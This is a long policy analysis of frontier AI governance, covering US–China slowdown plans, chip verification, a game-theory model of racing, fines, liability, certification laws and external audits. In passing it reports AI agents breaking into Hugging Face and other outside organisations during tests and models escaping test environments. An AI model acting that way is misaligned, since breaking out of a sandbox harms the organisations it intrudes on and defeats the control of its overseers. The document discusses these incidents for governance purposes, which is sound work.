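3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Parekh, relaying a Reuters report, says Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the news, so investors apparently did not expect these steps to cost much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic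 CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he has since said he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040; without the deal, it would arrive in 2030. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapsed.

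Even with this slowdown, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans would still have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want an international halt as soon as possible and have drafted a treaty for one. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). That ban would leave companies free to build weaker systems, but nobody knows exactly where the line between those systems and superintelligence lies.

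### What a slowdown would limit

Most plans limit computing power. Frontier AI requires it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. An agreement could cap the computation used in any one training run or the size of data centres. But better methods would weaken a cap on training runs, as they weaken the compute thresholds in the state laws. Some plans therefore also limit research, especially research that AI does itself.

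The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four limits, designed for American companies but meant to be extended abroad:

- **A temporary pause.** A company would use all its computing power to run existing models for customers, so it could not train new ones.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** At least 70 percent would go to running models for customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for making its models more capable.
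- **Older models for research.** A company could use AI to do AI research only if that AI had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's own waiting period is about a twentieth as long.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

The publication rule helps because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since much work does both. A company could still use the chips in its safety share to improve its models, but it would have to publish everything it did with them, so its competitors would get the results for free.

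The risk ceiling is closest to what people care about, but it depends on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well. The AI Futures Project's example allows each company a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe each month. At that rate, three companies would together have a 40 percent chance of causing one within about 17 months. The project admits that this is enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It thinks the United States might not be able to get the risk much lower while staying ahead of an unregulated China. A government could also use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder if the limit were a fixed share of computing power that applied to everyone.

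### How each side could check the other

Nuclear treaties offer a model for verifying a slowdown. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors visit regularly to check, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. Inspections can work between enemies. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*.

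For AI, each country would declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that such inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Chip companies' sales records and data on electricity use would help to show whether a declaration was complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators.

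Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. This seems optimistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* relied on public information and captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments could also demand private records, but smugglers are unlikely to keep accurate records. Even the missing 1.5 percent could matter. If the world had 20 million AI chips, it would be 300,000 chips, enough for about three supercomputers with 100,000 chips each. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

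Counting chips does not show what they are used for. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Engineers have proposed devices attached to the chips, or security features inside them, that would show an inspector what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. According to Astral Codex Ten, technology for monitoring declared data centres should be ready in one to two years. The draft treaty's *Article VII* comes with a warning that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so inspectors might have to stay on site.

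Critics can easily show how much is missing. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Both countries would also have to trust the monitoring hardware. The United States and Russia never managed to agree on a chip design for this purpose, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it.

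| Method | What it shows | Main gap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | How many chips a country should have | Smuggled or unrecorded chips | Possible now; no agreement requires it |
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Undeclared sites | Possible now, with access |
| Energy monitoring | Where large data centres are | Small or scattered sites; purpose of the work | Possible now |
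| Location checks on the chip | Whether a chip has moved | Tampering | Early stage |
| Monitoring of the chips' work | Whether a company is training or serving customers | Tampering; fear of spying | Mostly proposed |
| Evaluators inside companies | How staff and models do research | Depends on the company's cooperation | Under way at Anthropic |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy could make future agreements cheaper to verify and less threatening to security. That is the best reason to grant the modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*. Governments that disagree about whether to slow down could still fund the research, which would be slow to start in an emergency.

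### Why both sides race, and what could stop them

A simple game shows why a country might race even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Two countries, A and B, each choose to slow down or race, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for each country.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

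If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why slowing alone doesn't work.

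Now suppose the countries agree to slow, and inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*. If A cheats, it gets 4 if undetected but only 1 if caught, because B then starts racing too. Cheating therefore gives A an average of 4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement gives A 3, which is better when *d* is more than one third. With a 20 percent chance of detection, cheating gives A 3.4 on average, so A cheats. With a 50 percent chance, the average falls to 2.5, so A keeps the agreement.

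A detection rate of one third sounds achievable, but this calculation assumes that B will keep its word. If B cheats and A slows, A gets 1 if it detects the cheating and 0 if it doesn't. If A cheats too, it gets 1 for certain. When detection is 50 percent likely, A should therefore keep the agreement only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to keep it too. When detection is 80 percent likely, a one-in-eight chance that B will keep it is enough. Better inspection reduces the trust an agreement needs, but some trust is still necessary, as Friedman argues.

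Now suppose both countries believe that racing by either one could cause a disaster, and that this risk lowers each country's expected payoff by 0.5. Successful cheating is then worth 3.5, and the required detection rate falls to one sixth. If the expected loss is more than 1, neither country wants to race while the other is slowing, even without inspectors. A country that expects its rival to race will still race, because slowing alone would leave it behind and exposed to the same disaster. The exception is when a second racer would add more than 1 to the expected loss.

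The model uses invented numbers and leaves out that real governments choose repeatedly, under pressure from companies with their own aims. It also leaves out timing, since detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to catch up. Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest country. If they did so one time in ten and the agreement then collapsed, the required detection rate would rise from about 33 percent to 40 percent. The countries may also start from different positions, which matters most for the American objection.

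### The American case for keeping the lead

President Trump said in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that November that China was only "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win by racing ahead and attracting the world's developers. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the lead to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead.

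Huang sells the chips that a slowdown would limit, but his argument should still be answered on its merits. Whoever leads in AI may gain a lasting military advantage, and an authoritarian government could use it against other countries and its own people. An agreement might also bind the United States more tightly than China. American companies face whistleblowers, investigative journalists and courts, so a secret American project would probably leak sooner than a Chinese one. In the model, China would be less likely than the United States to be caught running a secret project.

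The argument is very strong against slowing alone, which gives the worst result in the table. Its strength against a joint slowdown depends on how the race would end. If Trump thinks the United States would win, racing against China might be worth 3.5 to him instead of 1, in which case no level of inspection would make an agreement attractive. Amodei and the AI Futures Project value racing much less because they think it could end with nobody in control of the winner's AI, and more accurate chip counts will not settle this disagreement.

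The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which distil American models and could steal their methods. This is plausible for developers that are close behind, but it would not stop a Chinese company from catching up with the American ones and then passing them. Amodei wants to keep export controls during any slowdown to protect the American lead. Qi, writing in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who see this as the same effort to contain China that Amodei's opponents support. Beijing has little reason to slow down if the agreement would keep it in second place. The incident channel that the two governments set up in September does not limit anyone's AI development.

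A slowdown would also be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. Voters may be more willing than investors to accept the cost. In an Associated Press and NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly.

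### Who would control the pace

Whoever enforced a slowdown would gain a great deal of power. Critics of Plan A compared its chip tracking to a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. That seems right for tracking the chips themselves, because inspectors would watch giant data centres full of specialised hardware, not people's laptops. But monitoring what the chips do could expose customers' private data unless the monitoring technology worked as intended.

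The greater danger is that officials would decide who may build the most powerful AI models. A government could give permits to friendly companies or keep the best models for its own army and police. The June order against Anthropic's models makes this easy to imagine. Inspectors could also use their visits to steal secrets.

Plan A is meant to spread power by making research public and letting many companies reach the frontier. That would help, but the published research would also show a secret project how to build what the agreement forbids. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make chips visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Without them, the United States and China could agree on every chip count and still deadlock over whether a new model was safe enough to train.

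Letting companies set the pace is a problem because the leader gains if everyone behind it has to slow down too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would instead give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. This would make the decision fairer, but governments would still have to enforce it.

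### Resilience instead of a slowdown

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different response in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, so they do not defend the status quo. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They also take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Models have improved much more on tasks with answers that a computer can check than on open-ended ones, and a lot of research is open-ended.

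They therefore want to reform institutions and build resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience means society can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. A hospital that keeps offline backups can go on treating patients after a cyberattack, whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can watch sewage for new viruses. These measures don't require inspectors in China or an accurate forecast of when AI will become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and that resilience avoids them.

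This is a strong answer to misuse, especially in cybersecurity, but a weaker one to automated research inside an AI company. A developer can use its models to build the next model without waiting for hospitals or schools to change, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had adopted one of those models for ordinary work. If control fails quickly, recovery may come too late. How much this matters depends on whether models learn to do open-ended research as well as they already write code.

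Institutions also need time to change. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", that is, to become more resilient to them. But a government can repair its hospitals' software without China's agreement, so that work need not wait for a treaty.

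## How law and voluntary mechanisms can be combined

Hardly any government relies on law alone or on promises alone. California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and in the EU companies can sign a voluntary code to help show that they obey a binding law. People who accept such mixtures still disagree about whether the voluntary part prepares the way for a law, supplies the details of one, or helps companies avoid one.

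### Preparing for law, completing it or displacing it

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, scholars of international relations and law, treat an agreement's hardness as a matter of degree. By their definition, an agreement is harder the more it obliges the parties, the more precise it is, and the more authority it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and enforce it. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses the same definition. The EU's rules for the riskiest models bind developers and have an enforcer, but they are soft in one respect because their wording is general. The Seoul commitments of 2024 set a precise date for publishing safety frameworks, but nobody could enforce it.

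Abbott and Snidal argue that governments prefer hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would do great damage, and soft law when they are uncertain about the facts or binding terms would take too long to negotiate. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, which helps explain why so many governments use a mixture of the two.

Soft law can lead to hard law when a vague treaty gains detail, an agreement among a few countries gains members, or a non-binding text becomes binding. The last has already happened with safety frameworks, which companies promised in Seoul and California made compulsory for large developers sixteen months later.

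Shaffer and Pollack add that governments also use soft law to counter hard law. In the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, each side promoted its approach in whichever international body favoured it. Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when states disagree about who should bear the costs. Their evidence concerns states, but companies have similar motives. A company that expects a law to cost it little may welcome a code that explains the law, while one that expects to lose from the law may offer a code instead.

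The first White House commitments date from July 2023, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Those commitments may have removed the pressure to legislate, but Congress might have done nothing anyway. The September 2026 accord allows for later codification but sets no date or condition for it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who favours light regulation, wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them (Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). A voluntary scheme could have an expiry date too, after which a stricter rule would apply unless companies had met a stated target.

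Most soft law has no such arrangement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2019. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their summary for Brookings, reports that governments created 36 percent of the programmes and that only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. The 30 percent figure is generous, since an internal committee could count as a mechanism. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not measure whether the programmes changed anyone's behaviour, but it suggests that organisations find it much easier to write principles than to arrange for anyone to apply them.

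### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed using legal and voluntary mechanisms on the same company, arranged as a pyramid. A regulator begins at the base with advice and persuasion, which are cheap and work on most companies. Persuasion works better when companies know that the regulator can impose penalties. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of the company's licence. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down.

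The EU's AI Office can take most of the enforcement steps between informal talks and a recall. When the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it had few options between voluntary testing and export controls. California can impose a fine, but it can't suspend a model if the company still doesn't comply.

A pyramid depends on the regulator and the company meeting many times, so that the regulator can learn whom to trust. This suits late paperwork and weak documentation, but not a model that could help someone start a pandemic, where the first serious violation may do irreversible harm. For such a model, the regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid. Long cooperation can also make officials reluctant to punish people they know well, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have access to the same information as the regulator.

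### When breaking a rule pays

A fine deters a company only if it is large enough and likely enough. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, and the authorities catch it with probability *p* and fine it *F*. The company profits on average whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could make an extra $50 million in profit by skipping required safety work and launching a model a month early. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, so the company would gain $49 million even if the state were certain to catch it. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine would be 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million. Breaking the rule would then pay only if the chance of detection were below about 8 percent (50 ÷ 600).

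| Maximum fine | Amount | Time the company takes to earn it | Detection needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 32 seconds | Impossible |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | Impossible |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | Impossible |
| EU, 3 percent of turnover | $600 million | 11 days | 8.3 percent |

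The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's deterrent, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, $60 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 83 percent for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. The comparison also slightly understates California's deterrent, because a prosecutor might find several violations in one episode. But at a 10 percent chance of detection, the state would need to prove more than 500 violations to outweigh the gain.

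A company also risks its reputation. If exposure would cost this developer $500 million in lost business, a 10 percent chance of detection would be just enough to deter it, even with a fine of only $1 million. This is the strongest argument for light penalties, but it depends on someone discovering the violation, so better detection may deter more than a bigger fine.

The same arithmetic applies to setting penalties for companies that confess. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a $600 million fine, concealing a violation costs a company $60 million on average. A regulator that wants the company to come forward must offer a penalty well below that, and lower still if confessing would drive customers away. If the maximum fine is $1 million, concealment costs only $100,000 on average, so a reduced penalty gives the company little incentive to confess.

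### Laws that cite a technical standard

American aviation law uses technical standards much as EU product law does. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the example of aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts compliance with DO-178C, a detailed standard from a private non-profit association, as proof that a manufacturer's software meets the safety rules.

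Two well-known documents could fill this role for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside firm can certify that a company meets them.

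Legislators have begun to refer to voluntary standards and frameworks in AI laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's framework or a similar one.

Neither document contains much for a court to test. Hadfield and Clark point out that Canada's toy rules specify how far a flame may travel along a doll's fabric in seven seconds. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company must adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess the impact of its systems and keep records, but it decides the technical details itself. Anthropic announced its certification under the standard in January 2025, and in 2026 its models broke into three outside organisations during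 tests. The standard does not specify how to seal a test environment, so the certificate was not wrong, but it provides little information about the dangers that concern frontier regulators.

More precise standards would solve this problem, which Hadfield and Clark call a "technical deficit", but could worsen a "democratic deficit". Engineers can decide how to prevent plane crashes because everyone agrees that they should be prevented, but people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by an algorithm, or how much risk of a pandemic to accept for faster medical research. The experts who write ISO standards mostly work for companies that will use them, and readers normally have to pay for access. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that standards which European law relies on must be freely available, but the ruling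 does not change who writes them.

A law that cites a particular edition of a standard goes out of date, but if it cites whatever edition is newest, as the Texas law does, an unelected body can change a company's legal position without a vote.

### Broken promises and government contracts

Consumer-protection law can turn some promises into obligations. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, even if no law required the company to promise anything. It did so against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025 the company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

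The FTC could use the same power against a frontier developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its safeguards. But the agency would have to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to customers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for violating the order that follows. A company can also avoid the risk by promising less. Where publishing is voluntary, strict enforcement would therefore discourage companies from publishing safety commitments. State disclosure laws help because they require developers to publish something.

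Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) describes how soft-law standards can encourage governments to buy AI responsibly. An agency could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless its developer had followed NIST's framework and allowed outside testing. The agency would not need a new statute to do this, and a company that changed its practices for a large government contract would probably follow the same practices for its other customers.

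However, procurement affects only companies that want government contracts, and the government may want something other than safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Purchasing conditions are quick to introduce, but a new administration can reverse them just as quickly.

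### Suing a developer

Liability law applies even where no legislature has written a rule for AI. In a negligence case, the person harmed must show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care toward them, failed to do so, and thereby caused the harm. Courts often look at what other companies do to decide what is reasonable, so a voluntary practice can gradually become a legal expectation.

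American courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find that a company following it was careless. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unfit, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, OpenAI might argue that it had tested its models much as others did, and that Anthropic's tests had failed in a similar way. The court would not have to accept that defense.

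California's AB 316, as published by CalMatters, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not use that defense, but it could still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. In explaining the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited concerns that existing law might not adequately address the unique risks of AI.

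The best-known American cases so far concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. That matters because a plaintiff in a product liability case can often win by showing that the product was defective, without proving that the maker was careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company has denied responsibility and argued that he misused ChatGPT. In both cases the family knew which product was involved and had records of the conversations, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

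The EU tried to make such cases easier to prove. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the system's output unless the company proved otherwise. Breaking some of the AI Act's safety rules could therefore have helped a victim win a private lawsuit. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

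A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require the victim to prove fault. A court can also presume a defect if the technical evidence is too complicated for the victim to explain. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

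Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make suing developers easier. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some suits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, but only if the developers had published specified information about the model.

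### What insurers can add

If developers can be sued, they may want insurance, which gives insurers a financial reason to check their safety practices. An insurer can charge careful companies less, require particular safeguards and refuse to cover companies that don't adopt them. For example, if a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance would save an insurer covering the full loss an average of $500,000 a year, and it could pass some of that on as a lower premium.

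Insurers need data on past losses to estimate such chances, and frontier AI has caused few. A single flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Some insurers have responded by declining to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other firms sell special cover to companies whose AI systems pass a test.

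A badly designed liability system can make insurance harder to get. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that American manufacturers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance in the 1980s because nobody could predict what courts would award. Even when insurance is available, it covers losses only up to the policy's limit, so the insurer has little reason to prevent catastrophic losses beyond what it and the developer could pay.

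### Should a certificate protect a developer from suit?

Dean Ball wrote his proposal while a fellow at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private certification. He thinks courts are poorly suited to setting standards for frontier developers. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they produce few precedents. The judges and juries who decide the rest have no special knowledge of AI, and lawyers have a reason to sue the richest company involved rather than the most careless. By his account, only about half the money awarded in such litigation reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

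He therefore proposes a safe harbour, which works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. While certified, the developer is protected from claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
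4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it for breaking the standards.
5. The commission audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a general platform, like electricity. Nobody sues a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. Nearly every human action involves intelligence, so an AI developer could foresee almost any misuse. But Ball does not want to shield developers from all liability. In April 2025 he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online, the company could and probably should be liable. The July break-in came close to that example, and his safe harbour would not have covered it.

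The comparison with telephones has two weaknesses. A model may supply the plan for a fraud and much of the skill, whereas a telephone line supplies neither. Telephone and electricity companies also accept compulsory regulation, as Ball acknowledges, while his scheme is optional. A victim would bear much of the cost, because the person who misused the model may be anonymous or have no money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

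A California bill has tested how much legal protection legislators will accept for certified developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they had engaged in intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield". It noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself, and that the state's chamber of commerce and its consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

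By May 2025 the protection had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). The bill stalled that year anyway. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of protection.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set requirements for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

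These differences could change the outcome of a lawsuit. Suppose a thief uses a certified model to empty a company's bank account, and the company sues the developer for carelessly leaving out a safeguard. Under the first version, the developer would win unless the company proved intentional misconduct. Under the second, the company would have to overcome, with evidence, the presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Under the law as passed, the jury would hear about the audit and weigh it with the other evidence.

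The final version seems the fairest of the three as long as nobody knows how good the certifiers will be. A careful developer should benefit in court from a useful audit, but a victim should still be able to win if the audit was superficial. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a flexible framework. However, developers now have little legal reason to volunteer, so the law's success may depend on whether customers and insurers ask for certificates. Elsewhere the idea is at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

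Voluntary standards may also become binding in practice. An earlier draft of the law would have had a seven-member commission write the standards, and the state's chamber of commerce asked whether they would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Under the final law, which dropped the commission, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. But a plaintiff's lawyer could still ask a jury why a rich developer ignored a standard that its competitors followed.

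### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Hadfield and Clark, 2020) proposes making private regulation compulsory. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete on price and method, perhaps by inventing better automated tests, but all would have to meet the government's targets or lose their licences. The proposal is meant to keep elected governments in control of the goals while attracting private investment in the tools for regulating AI.

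Amodei names regulatory markets as one way to run the compulsory tests he wants. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that has much in common with the idea. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill would have a federal centre license private verifiers and require each large developer to hire one twice a year. The verifiers would mainly check compliance with the act and judge whether the developer's own safety framework was adequate, so they would have less freedom to design rules than Hadfield and Clark intend.

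The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies recognised by the US government to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling, and the agencies gave high grades to risky ones. Government recognition did not prevent this, because the government was not checking whether the grades were right.

Checking would be even harder for rare disasters. Suppose the companies under one private regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under another have a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be 90 percent under the first regulator and 99 percent under the second. The government could hardly tell the regulators apart by results, although the annual risk was ten times as high under the first. It would have to either judge them on more frequent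 events, such as models getting out of a test environment, or plant known faults in a system and count how many each regulator finds.

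## Whether outside audits can verify what companies say

Most plans for frontier AI now rely on outsiders to check what companies report, and the White House accord is about to put this into practice. On 3 December 2026 the White House published dates for promises six companies made in September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The companies agreed the dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

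The promises are still voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards they are meant to apply. If they help write those standards, they will later be checking their own work.

### Three different checks

People use "audit" for three checks that need different evidence. A compliance audit shows whether a company followed its own process, an adequacy review shows whether that process is good enough, and a safety assessment shows whether the model is dangerous.

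Suppose a developer's framework says that before each release, novices will spend two weeks trying to plan how to make a pathogen with the model's help. A compliance auditor needs only dated records to confirm that they did. Someone judging whether the test is adequate has to know whether two weeks is long enough and whether the developer recruited suitable novices. A safety assessor has to work with the model itself, and may find a danger that nobody had written a test for.

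| Check | Plans that centre on it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Google's, at first; the White House accord; probably Illinois's yearly audits from 2028 | The company may have followed a weak process |
| Adequacy review | Anthropic's June framework; the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill | A sensible process can still miss a danger |
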